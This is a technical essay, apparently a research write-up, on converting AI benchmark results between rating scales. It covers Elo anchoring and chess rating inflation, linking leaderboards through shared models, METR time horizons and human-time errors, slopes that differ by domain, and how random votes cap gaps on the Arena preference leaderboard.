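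A leaderboard can fix the average rating of all its models or the rating of one of them. If it fixes the average, ratings move whenever the set of models changes. Suppose ten AI models average 1500 and an eleventh joins at 1700. The average would rise to 1518, so the operator has to subtract 18 points from every model. If a model rated 1300 leaves the original ten instead, the other nine lose 22 points each. AI leaderboards keep adding strong models and dropping weak ones, so under this rule a model's rating falls over time even though its weights stay the same.

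Fixing one member's rating avoids this, but any error in that member's results then shifts every other rating. If the anchor performs 15 points above its true strength by chance, every other model is rated 15 points too low. The Epoch Capabilities Index fixes the scores of two models, which sets its unit as well as its zero point.

### Inflation and deflation in chess

In the plain Elo system, the winner of a game gains the points the loser loses, so the total number of points changes only when players join or leave. A novice who joins at 1000 and retires at 1800 has taken 800 points from other players, so the ratings of people whose strength hasn't changed tend to fall. In 1995 the American chess federation acknowledged that many young players were improving faster than their ratings. Established players lost points to them, and some quit chess as a result.

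Ratings at the top of the world list rose instead. The best 100 players averaged about 2550 from 1975 to 1985, 2644 in July 2000 and 2703 in July 2012. One suspected cause is that the world federation used to remove anyone whose rating fell below 2200. Players whose true strength was just under 2200 stayed on the list only while they were overrated, and they passed their surplus points to their opponents when they lost.

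The ratings alone can't show whether the top players got better or the scale moved, so Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used evidence from outside the rating pool. They had a strong chess program evaluate moves by players at each rating, and found little or no rating inflation between 1976 and 2009.

Among lower-rated players, the problem was deflation. In 2023 Jeff Sonas, who studies chess ratings, reported that some lower-rated players were scoring up to 15% better against higher-rated ones than the formula predicted. In March 2024 the world federation raised every rating R below 2000 by 0.4 × (2000 − R). A rating of 1000 became 1400 and a rating of 1500 became 1700, so the gap shrank from 500 points to 300. This changed the unit as well as the zero point, and comparisons between ratings from before and after that month have to correct for both.

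AI models with fixed weights don't improve between contests, so a pool that fits all its results together doesn't lose points in this way. Its ratings can still drift when the operator changes the anchor, the calculation or the kind of contest.

### Linking two scales through shared members

Because each pool has its own zero point, comparing ratings from two leaderboards requires some members that belong to both. The usual link is a straight line:

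rating in pool 2 = shift + stretch × rating in pool 1

Using the shared members only, calculate the average and standard deviation of their ratings in each pool. Then

stretch = standard deviation in pool 2 / standard deviation in pool 1

shift = average in pool 2 − stretch × average in pool 1

This treats both pools alike, so converting a rating to the other pool and back returns the original number. A regression line predicts better when the ratings are noisy, but it works in only one direction.

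One shared member is enough to estimate the shift if the stretch is known, and two are enough to estimate both. At least three are needed to notice that a straight line doesn't fit. Both pools also have to measure the same ability. Claude Fable 5 was rated 1510 on Arena's text board and 1307 on its vision board. Adding 203 points to every vision rating would assume that the model is exactly as good with images as with text, relative to the other models.

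METR's change of task set in January 2026 gives a real case to practise on. METR published horizons on both sets for these seven AI models:

| AI model | Horizon on 170 tasks (minutes) | Horizon on 228 tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

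The stretch is 1.27 on a log scale, so one doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponds to 1.27 doublings on the new one. METR's doubling time since 2023 changed by almost the same ratio, from 165 days to 131. But the stretch depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4, and without them it is only 1.06. Their horizons are between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with task length, so a small change in the tasks can change their horizons a lot.

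Extending the line beyond the shared members is even riskier. The line converts GPT-2's horizon of about 2 seconds on the old set to a quarter of a second. That makes no sense, because METR's shortest task takes a second and all the tasks it added came from HCAST, where the shortest take about a minute. METR didn't remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and joined their old horizons to the new ones without adjustment, which was the better choice here.

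METR also changed the software that runs the AI models, so the shared members weren't quite the same in both sets of results. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, though some of this is chance.

### Predicting a fourth AI model from three

A worked example can use the Epoch Capabilities Index as the rating, because its zero point is also set by convention. The horizons of the first three models come from METR's January figures.

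| AI model | ECI | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | to be predicted |

The three models have an average ECI score of 147.3, and the geometric mean of their horizons is 160 minutes. A regression line fitted to the three models rises by 0.26 horizon doublings per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 7.7 points above the average, which corresponds to 2.0 doublings, so its predicted horizon is about four times 160 minutes, or 10.7 hours.

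METR's figure of 12 hours postdates the March correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so the figure comparable with the other three could be as high as 15 hours. The prediction is close either way, mostly by luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same ECI but quite different horizons, so the points scatter around the line by about 0.4 doublings. With only three points and two fitted parameters, the 95% interval for the fourth model extends by a factor of 400 in each direction. With the same scatter and spread of ECIs, five shared models would reduce this to a factor of 3.7, and ten to 2.3.

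With so few shared models, it is better to take the stretch from another study and estimate only the shift. The regression by Ho and colleagues gives 4.5 ECI points per doubling, which changes the prediction to 8.8 hours. That is further from METR's figure, but the interval shrinks to a factor of about 3 each way, not counting the error in the 4.5 figure.

Elo ratings from graded contests can be converted to time horizons in the same way, with 101 points per doubling of the horizon when the opponents are METR's tasks. If three shared models averaged a rating of 1450 and a horizon of 160 minutes, a fourth model rated 1551 would have a predicted horizon of 320 minutes.

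### Errors along a chain of links

Evaluators keep replacing benchmarks, so comparing AI models released years apart can take several links, each with different shared members. If the errors in the links' shifts are independent, the total error grows with the square root of the number of links, so errors of 20 points per link add up to about 40 points after four links and 60 after nine. Errors in the same direction add up in full, so nine links that are each 20 points too low put the result off by 180 points.

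Choosing the top models on each leaderboard as shared members can cause errors of this second kind, because those models were on average a little lucky. They tend to do slightly worse in the next pool, so every link comes out too low. Errors in the stretch multiply instead, so if five links each overstate it by 5%, the chain overstates it by 28%.

Chess can't avoid the chain because players age and retire, but AI evaluators could by keeping a few old models in every pool, as long as those models remain available. METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models on the enlarged set, partly because some were no longer public.

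### Who does the work

Human times make it unnecessary, at least in principle, to link rating pools. A minute is the same length on every benchmark and zero minutes means no work, so anyone can time people on a new set of tasks and report horizons in the same unit. Nguyen and Fithian call this outside anchor the key idea of METR's plot and mention the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading ability, as an earlier example.

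Minutes are a real unit, but how many a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a handful of issues in METR's own code. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

On those issues, a ten-hour horizon in contractor time would be between 33 minutes and two hours in maintainer time. The difference is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

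METR also timed tasks of different lengths in different ways. Its employees did the SWAA tasks, and their times excluded reading the general instructions. Contractors did the HCAST tasks and earned bonuses for speed. The RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours because that is how long people had to work on them.

### How noisy the human times are

Barry estimated for METR that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, after comparing different people's successful attempts at the same task. The estimate that 80% of experts' guesses are within a factor of 4 comes from tasks that people completed after an expert had guessed the time. The average of four successful attempts at a task should be within a factor of about 1.6 of its true length 80% of the time.

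Many tasks have no human attempts to average, so their times have to be estimated. Kwa and colleagues used estimates for 21 of 169 tasks (12%). In the enlarged set, 29% of tasks have estimated times, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The share is much higher among long tasks, as METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

METR's fit treats all these times as exact. The table restates the results of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, in doublings and in Elo points (101 points per doubling).

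| Change to the human times | Effect on the horizons | Doublings | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating them as uncertain | Confidence intervals 14% wider | – | – |
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | 1.2 | 121 |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28 to 47% longer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 36 to 56 |

Failed attempts matter because someone who gives up after three hours has shown that the task takes that person more than three hours. Only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so METR's averages leave out nearly half the attempts. In a note for METR, Kwa defends excluding failures, arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. For example, contractors could earn more by giving up early and moving on to another task. The true correction is therefore probably smaller than 28 to 47%, but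 not zero.

### Errors that change the growth rate

Suppose every recorded time is c times the true one. METR's equation then becomes

β(ln ch − ln ct) = β(ln h − ln t)

so the fit gives the same slope and the same success rates, and every horizon is c times too long. The c cancels from the ratio of any two horizons, which is why ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% while the horizons moved by up to a factor of 2.3.

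The growth rate does change if the error depends on task length. Suppose

recorded time = c × (true time)^k

Each true doubling now appears as k doublings. If recorded times are correct at one minute but double the true times at 16 hours, with the error growing evenly on a logarithmic scale, k is 1.11. A recorded doubling time of 131 days would then correspond to a true one of 146 days. The fitted slope is also β/k instead of β. The two errors cancel when we multiply the number of doublings by the Elo points per doubling, so the gain in ability is correct even though the growth in hours is not. The gain is wrong if we combine these horizons with a slope from another set of tasks.

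Kwa argues that errors of this kind hardly matter for the long-run trend, because METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. A twofold error at the top therefore changes the growth rate over the whole range by only about 8%. The same error matters much more over a shorter period. Horizons of one hour and 12 hours are only 3.6 doublings apart, so it changes the growth rate between them by 28%. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could have misjudged the acceleration in 2025 in this way, since most of the longer tasks have no measured times.

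Random noise can have a similar effect. With separate slopes, Barry's correction for noise cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36% but hardly changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. This correction would lengthen the doubling time by roughly 9% over the period from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Barry stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

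SWE-bench Verified may be an example of a large error. Its human times are guesses at how long tasks would take engineers who have had a few hours to get to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these guesses were furthest below their contractors' times on the easiest tasks, which makes weak AI models' horizons too short and growth look too fast. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for AI models from 2024.

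ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people did the harder tasks. If they did, this bias would have the opposite effect, and true growth would be faster than METR reports.

### Human players in the pool

A third option is to let people compete in the same pool as the AI models and set the zero point at their rating. This method needs only successes and failures, not working times.

Chess programs had an anchor of this kind while people could still beat them. By 2023 the best programs had ratings above 3500, while the highest rating a person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. If both numbers were on one scale, Carlsen would score under 3% against such a program. Ignoring draws, an estimate of the rating gap from 100 games has a standard error of 35 points when the players are equal, but about 106 points when the gap is this large. The main lists for chess programs now use only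 games between programs, so their ratings are not directly comparable with human ones.

On METR's tasks, the human rating also depends on how hard people tried. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human horizon of around eight hours. They measured about an hour and a half, which they consider artificially low because contractors had an incentive to give up early. The human data alone therefore leave the zero point uncertain by more than two doublings.

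*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses these people as its baseline, but their success falls more slowly with task length than an AI model's does, so no single rating describes them. An AI model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.84 would lead the human curve, which has a 98-minute horizon and a slope of 0.56, by 222 Elo points on 15-minute tasks and by 20 points on 16-hour tasks. A human anchor on this scale therefore has to come with a task length, as well as a description of the people and what they were paid to do.

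## Checking whether one constant holds across domains and benchmarks

The 101 Elo points per doubling comes from METR's software tasks. Restating a gain as hours of office work or web browser use requires a slope for that kind of work. Estimated slopes for other domains range from about 2.0 down to zero, and a time horizon isn't useful when the slope is near zero.

### What a different discrimination does

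On a question with discrimination a, an ability gap of Δ between two AI models equals aΔ logits, or 173.7 × aΔ Elo points.

A time horizon brings in a second number. Suppose that a task's difficulty is c + k ln t, where k is the extra ability a task demands when the logarithm of human time rises by one. Then

logit P = a(θ − c − k ln t)

The horizon slope β is a × k, and one doubling is worth 120 × a × k Elo points.

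Suppose k is 1 in two domains, but discrimination is 0.6 in one and 1.5 in the other. If an AI model gains one unit of ability, its horizon becomes 2.7 times as long in both.

| | Discrimination 0.6 | Discrimination 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks as long as the old horizon | 50% to 65% | 50% to 82% |
| Gain in Elo points | 104 | 261 |
| Elo points per doubling | 72 | 181 |
| True growth of the horizon | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
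| Growth calculated at 101 points per doubling | 2.0 times | 6.0 times |

You can't tell from a fitted slope how much of it comes from a and how much from k. A domain with an a of 0.3 and a k of 2 also has a slope of 0.6 and 72 Elo points per doubling, but there one more unit of ability makes the horizon only 1.6 times as long. The slopes of two domains are therefore enough to convert Elo points into hours within each domain, but converting hours in one domain into hours in the other requires AI models tested in both.

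### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. In mid-2025, horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether an AI model can operate a computer or a website, but grew at a similar pace. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. No AI model appears in both the driving data and the other benchmarks, so nothing links the two scales.

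For computer use, METR had only overall scores on OSWorld, and an overall score can't determine both a horizon and a slope. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its own tasks, about 0.87 (METR gives it as 0.6 per doubling), and solved for the horizon. The resulting horizon is 50 times shorter, which puts computer use 5.6 doublings behind, or about two years at four months per doubling. Because the slope was assumed, this result can't show whether computer use differs only in its zero point.

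Using the wrong slope gives the wrong growth rate for the time horizon. Suppose a benchmark's tasks all take people 20 minutes, and the best score rises from 20% to 80%. With a slope of 0.87, the horizon grows 24-fold, from 4 minutes to 98. With a slope of 1.5, it grows about sixfold, from 8 minutes to 50. METR found this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, where the assumed slope made progress look faster than the fitted slope did.

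Even the fitted LiveCodeBench slope depends on guesses about how long the problems take people. Kwa estimated 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on personal experience practising for job interviews. For the slope to match the one for METR's own tasks, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones instead of five times. That implies a slope of roughly 2.0. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder for reasons other than length.

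In later studies, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon varies by domain. It is about 12 hours on METR's tasks. On hacking tasks it is about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, which reports a study by Lyptus Research with ten professional security experts. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives it 38 hours on WeirdML's machine learning problems, though it relies on language models' predictions of how long humans would take.

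Growth rates also differ, though less than these horizons do. WeirdML horizons doubled every 4.8 months from mid-2023, against 4.3 months on METR's 228 tasks since 2023. Lyptus found that hacking horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, about half as fast as METR's over the same period, although it capped how much text the AI models could process. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that 80% horizons for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months, and two newer AI models later beat the 4.7-month trend. These estimates are too unstable to justify publishing a separate growth constant for hacking.

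### Where human time hardly predicts success

On Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.2, and success wouldn't fall to 50% until videos lasted more than 1,000 minutes. To check whether long stretches of irrelevant footage were hiding the effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the relevant segments. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the segments' length, but the interval around that estimate included zero.

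Video length and price are both poor stand-ins for the time a person needs for a task. A person can skip through a long video to find the answer. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the fee for a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

Even properly measured human times can fail to predict how hard a task is for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) estimates how long a skilled user needs for each of its computer tasks. Of the tasks that take under 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for AI agents, 44% were of medium difficulty and 44% were hard. These percentages are ninths, so the group may be as small as nine tasks. The paper attributes the result to agents' difficulty seeing and operating the screen, which can ruin a short task as easily as a long one. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* describes the opposite case, in which AI models quickly find information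 in texts that would take most people days to read.

The largest study outside software is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They turned 6,648 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations into short written assignments, gave these to 41 AI models, and had experienced workers grade more than 60,000 answers from 1 to 9. A grade of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the logit of acceptance by 0.27, a β of 0.12. The same kind of regression on METR's data gave a drop of 1.08, a β of 0.47. This β is below Barry's 0.84, probably because the regression pools AI models with very different horizons, which flattens the curve.

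With a slope of 0.12, a small change in success rate greatly changes the horizon. The curves fitted by Mertens and colleagues give a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, averaged over all 41 models. Raising the passing standard to the work of an average employee (a grade of 8) lowers average success only from 60% to 50%, but cuts the horizon to 2.6 hours.

When each doubling of the time horizon requires few logits, a small gain in ability looks like fast growth. Mertens and colleagues calculate that horizons doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's 228 tasks since 2023. But each doubling required a gain of only 0.08 logits, so models gained about 63 Elo points a year, compared with about 280 on METR's tasks. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in success rates.

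The human times were the graders' own estimates, and errors in them could flatten the slope. But the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, so they explain little of the difference. The format of the assignments may matter more. Each description was about 150 words long and each answer at most 700, which seems too short for a week's work.

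The table shows how much the choice of slope changes a conversion.

| Domain | Horizon slope β | Elo points per doubling | Horizon multiplier for 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | about 2.0 | 241 | 1.3 |
| METR's 228 tasks | 0.84 | 101 | 2.0 |
| METR's cut-off for a meaningful horizon | 0.36 | 43 | 4.9 |
| Video-MME | about 0.2 | 24 | 18 |
| Written office tasks | 0.12 | 14 | 135 |

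### Did sharper benchmarks create the 2024 acceleration?

Discrimination can also change over time, as evaluators replace old benchmarks with new ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon 40% faster that October. Lewis suggests in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that some of this acceleration may come from the measuring instruments.

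In the ECI, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The ratio is about two without the penalty that Epoch AI's older fitting method placed on steep slopes. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which arrived at about the same time and work through a problem in writing before answering, are strong in the same subjects. An index that shifts towards those subjects will show these models improving faster.

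The statistical model allows for steeper slopes, so they would not create an acceleration on their own. A rise from 50% to 73% counts as 10 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and as 6.7 points on one with a slope of 0.15. This correction fails if benchmarks don't follow the logistic curve that the ECI assumes, or if the new ones measure a partly different ability. Lewis accepts that the pattern would look much the same if the correction had worked. Older benchmarks might also have shallow slopes because most of the AI models in the data are too strong for them.

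Lewis makes a similar argument about the join in METR's task set between the very short SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST ones. An HCAST task resembles a series of SWAA-sized steps, all of which must go right, so a small gain on each step becomes a large gain on the task. In logits, however, the effect is modest. If an AI model gets each of ten steps right 93.3% of the time, it completes the task 50% of the time. One more logit on every step raises these rates to 97.4% and 77%, a gain of 1.2 logits on the task. If β is the same on both sides of the join, horizons above it would grow about 20% faster for the same gain per step, which is half of the 40% acceleration. But the timing fits poorly, because GPT-4 already had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, well past the join, and the acceleration came in 2024.

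Four months before Lewis's post, Epoch AI had published its own cross-checks in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight curves to each of four measures and compared how well they predicted the results of later AI models. A pair of straight lines did best on the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics questions, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line did best on WeirdML.

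Lewis and Epoch AI explain the WeirdML result differently. Lewis treats WeirdML as a control because it is a single benchmark, with no join between benchmarks and no changing mix of subjects. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML gives AI models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also notes that WeirdML has only a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures are less independent than they look, since all draw heavily on mathematics or programming. Ho and colleagues also found that their method for detecting accelerations falsely detected one in 38% of simulated histories that had no acceleration.

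Progress in mathematics and programming probably did speed up, and changes in the set of tests probably made the speedup look larger than it was. For conversions, the difference in size between the two accelerations matters more than their cause. If ECI growth rose 1.9-fold and horizon growth 1.4-fold, the number of ECI points per doubling rose by about a third. A constant of 5 points per doubling today would have been about 3.7 before 2024.

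### More than one ability

Every conversion so far has assumed that one number describes an AI model. With two abilities, the equation becomes

logit P = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b

Suppose that software tasks depend only on the first of two abilities, with a weight of 1, and mathematics questions depend on both, with weights of ½. An AI model that gains one unit of each ability improves by one logit in each subject. Another model that gains two units of the first ability and none of the second improves by two logits in software and one in mathematics. The constant for converting mathematics gains to software gains is therefore 1 for the first model and 2 for the second. A single constant works only if developers improve the two abilities in a fixed ratio.

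Researchers disagree about how many distinct abilities benchmark scores reflect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between AI models. One combination accounted for a very large share. A second, associated with being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics, accounted for barely more than would be expected from random data. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two other studies of language models' results, one that found three factors and another that found only one.

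*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) finds four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. Its four-ability fit predicted left-out scores much better than a single-ability fit. But the data included human test-takers, who find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science hard, while many AI models are the opposite. Some of the improvement must therefore come from separating people from machines. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities unless assumptions were added.

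A second ability can make a particular conversion inaccurate even if its effect is too weak to show up clearly across all AI models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates of Claude Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index put the model on trend, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that the estimates differ because Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks.

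### Testing a constant before carrying it over

The most direct test is to fit a slope in each domain and check whether the slopes differ by more than their errors would explain. Mertens and colleagues report slopes for 22 groups of occupations, from −0.39 per tenfold increase in time for personal care to +0.21 for farming, and conclude that they differ sharply. But the small groups have very large errors. A standard chi-squared test on the published slopes and errors gives about 29 with 21 degrees of freedom. If all the slopes were equal, chance would produce a larger value about 12% of the time, so one shallow slope is still a reasonable description of all 22 groups. The gap between these slopes and METR's is far too large to explain by chance.

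The next step is to test whether separate slopes for each domain predict results on left-out task families better than one slope for all domains. Barry, and later Nguyen and Fithian, applied the same test to the slopes of AI models. Both fits should give each AI model its own ability in each domain, so that they differ only in the slope. A conversion should use separate slopes only if they predict better.

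The next check is whether AI models rank differently in different domains. If only one ability matters and every discrimination is positive, the more able model should do better in every domain, whatever the slopes. A reversal too large to be noise therefore points to a second ability. Anthropic's models are a mild example. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that they had an advantage in software in most generations, but that their deficit in mathematics had shrunk to less than one ECI point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

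However, stable rankings don't prove that a constant holds. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but even with a perfect rank correlation, one slope could be five times the other.

Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity can't show whether one domain is improving faster than another in the long run. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method scales all of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can still show that a family of AI models is unusually strong in one subject, or that it made a one-off jump.

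### One constant, several or none

A single constant is justified when the domains' slopes agree within their errors and separate slopes don't improve predictions. If the slopes clearly differ, but human time predicts success within each domain and AI models rank in mostly the same order across domains, it is better to publish one constant per domain and state where the human times came from. Converting hours between two domains then requires a separate constant, fitted to AI models tested in both.

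When a benchmark's slope is too low, a conversion constant isn't worth publishing, because a small error in the slope changes the result too much. For a gain of 100 Elo points, an error of 0.1 in either direction puts the horizon multiplier between 1.8 and 2.2 if the slope is 0.84, but between 3.5 and 9.2 if it is 0.36. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis when more than half of the AI models have a slope under 0.36, and suggests that the plain percentage score may be more informative for such benchmarks.

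## Checking whether preference votes can be converted

All the slopes so far come from gradable tasks. On a preference leaderboard such as Arena, visitors vote for the answer they prefer, so the ratings depend on the voters as well as the AI models. Rating gaps can therefore be smaller than the gaps in ability or have little to do with them.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

An Arena visitor can choose one of the two answers, declare a tie or mark both as bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the visitor casts it before seeing the models' names. Visitors can then continue with a new pair. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published when Arena was called LMArena, found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session.

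According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, publicly available models usually have equal chances of being chosen for a pair, though Arena adjusts these chances for reasons such as user experience. Every pair includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of pairs contain only public models. Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes.

Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for the style of the answers:

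logit P(A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, introduced this adjustment for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The fit estimates γ from all the votes, so the ratings compare models as if their answers had equal length and similar formatting. For example, if doubling an answer's length multiplied its odds of winning by 1.2, the adjustment would remove a 32-point advantage from a model that wrote twice as much as its opponents. It may also remove credit for real ability if stronger models write longer answers because they cover more of the question. In August 2025 Arena switched its search leaderboard back to the plain Bradley–Terry model because style affected those votes differently, so ratings on different leaderboards may not be adjusted for the same factors.

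If a tie counts as half a win for each side, ties shrink the gaps between models, as they do on graded tests. Suppose voters who have a preference favour A over B by 2 to 1, a gap of 120 points. If 30% of all votes are ties, A's score falls to 62% and the gap to 83 points. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions. These votes include no ties, because Arena discards sessions in which the visitor skips the vote. Adding them could therefore widen the gaps slightly even though no model has changed.

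### The ceiling set by random votes

Some visitors vote without reading, and others can't tell which answer is better. If a share r of votes is random, and the remaining voters prefer A with probability p, then

observed win rate = r/2 + (1 − r)p

With 20% random votes, an AI model whose answers are always better wins all of the other 80% and half of the random ones, or 90% in total. Those are odds of 9 to 1, a gap of 382 Elo points, and no improvement in the model can increase it. In general,

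largest possible gap = 400 × log₁₀((2 − r)/r)

| Random votes | Highest win rate | Largest possible gap | A true gap of 100 points appears as | A true gap of 400 points appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 636 | 95 | 361 |
| 10% | 95% | 512 | 90 | 327 |
| 20% | 90% | 382 | 79 | 272 |
| 40% | 80% | 241 | 59 | 187 |

Small gaps shrink by about the share of random votes, and large ones shrink by more. The correction has the same form as the one for guessing and wrong answer keys:

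p = (observed win rate − r/2) / (1 − r)

The ceiling applies to a single pair of models, so the whole leaderboard can cover a wider range. Suppose three models have true ratings spaced 400 points apart. With 20% random votes, neighbours appear 272 points apart, which puts the top model 544 points above the bottom one. Direct votes between those two would show a gap of only 367 points. The fitted gap therefore depends on how often Arena pairs models that are far apart.

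To estimate r, an evaluator can show the same pair of answers to two voters. If careful voters always agreed with each other, the two would agree in ½ + ½(1 − r)² of cases, which is 82% when r is 20%. Careful voters also differ in taste, so the formula gives an upper limit on r. Since September 2025, Arena has tried to reduce r by removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, which should also widen the gaps a little.

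The three Arena gaps compared earlier with gaps in the Epoch Capabilities Index were smaller than predicted, and random votes could explain some of the shortfall. If 24% of votes on the code board were random, the predicted gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 would shrink from 132 points to the actual 98. On the text board, 37% random votes would shrink the predicted gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-20b from 367 points to the actual 188. But shrinking the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on that board from 152 points to 1 would take 99% random votes, which would have made the 188-point gap impossible.

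### How ratings can level off while horizons grow

Even a careful voter can't pick the better model when a request is so easy that both models answer it well, so their vote affects the ratings much as a random vote would. The share of such requests grows as models improve, unless voters ask harder questions.

Suppose the best model's time horizon grows tenfold every year, which corresponds to gaining 337 Elo points a year on graded tasks. Each year, fewer requests are hard enough for voters to see the difference between the new best model and the previous one.

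| Year | Growth in horizon | Requests that show a difference | New model's win rate against the old one | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 60% | 72% | 168 points |
| 2 | 10 times | 30% | 61% | 79 points |
| 3 | 10 times | 10% | 54% | 26 points |

After three years, the horizon is 1,000 times as long and the rating gains have nearly stopped. Converting the last rating gain at 101 points per doubling would imply that the horizon grew by 20%, when it grew tenfold. A plateau on a preference leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of a plateau in ability, since ratings would level off whether or not ability did.

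### Easy and hard requests

If easy requests hide differences between models, the gaps should be wider on hard ones. In November 2025 Arena launched Arena Expert, a ranking based on the 5.5% of requests that need the deepest and most specific reasoning. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 AI models on these and on general requests, using data from 1 December 2025. On general requests, Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 1460 and Grok 4.1 was rated 1465. On expert requests, Claude Opus 4.5 led by 105 points, with 1545 to Grok 4.1's 1440. Because expert requests are only 5.5% of the total, a 105-point lead on them adds less than 6 points to an overall lead.

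The general and expert votes must measure partly different abilities, so no single constant can convert one rating into the other. If hard requests only made voters more sensitive and stretched every gap, Grok 4.1's 5-point lead would have grown to 10 or 20 points. Models with nearly equal general ratings would also have nearly equal expert ratings.

The difference is systematic, with reasoning models typically doing 15 points better on expert requests than their general ratings predicted and other models 9 points worse. A conversion from general ratings would probably understate the time horizons of reasoning models. But the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 did 85 points better than predicted without extended reasoning and only 52 points better with it.

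Some evaluators use an AI model as the judge instead of people. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of 20 AI models and found a rank correlation of about 0.95 with Arena's ratings. The correlation rose to 0.964 when every model was compared with every other instead of with one fixed opponent. The two rankings agree closely, but this doesn't show that the gaps between models are the same size.

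### Preferences that go in a circle

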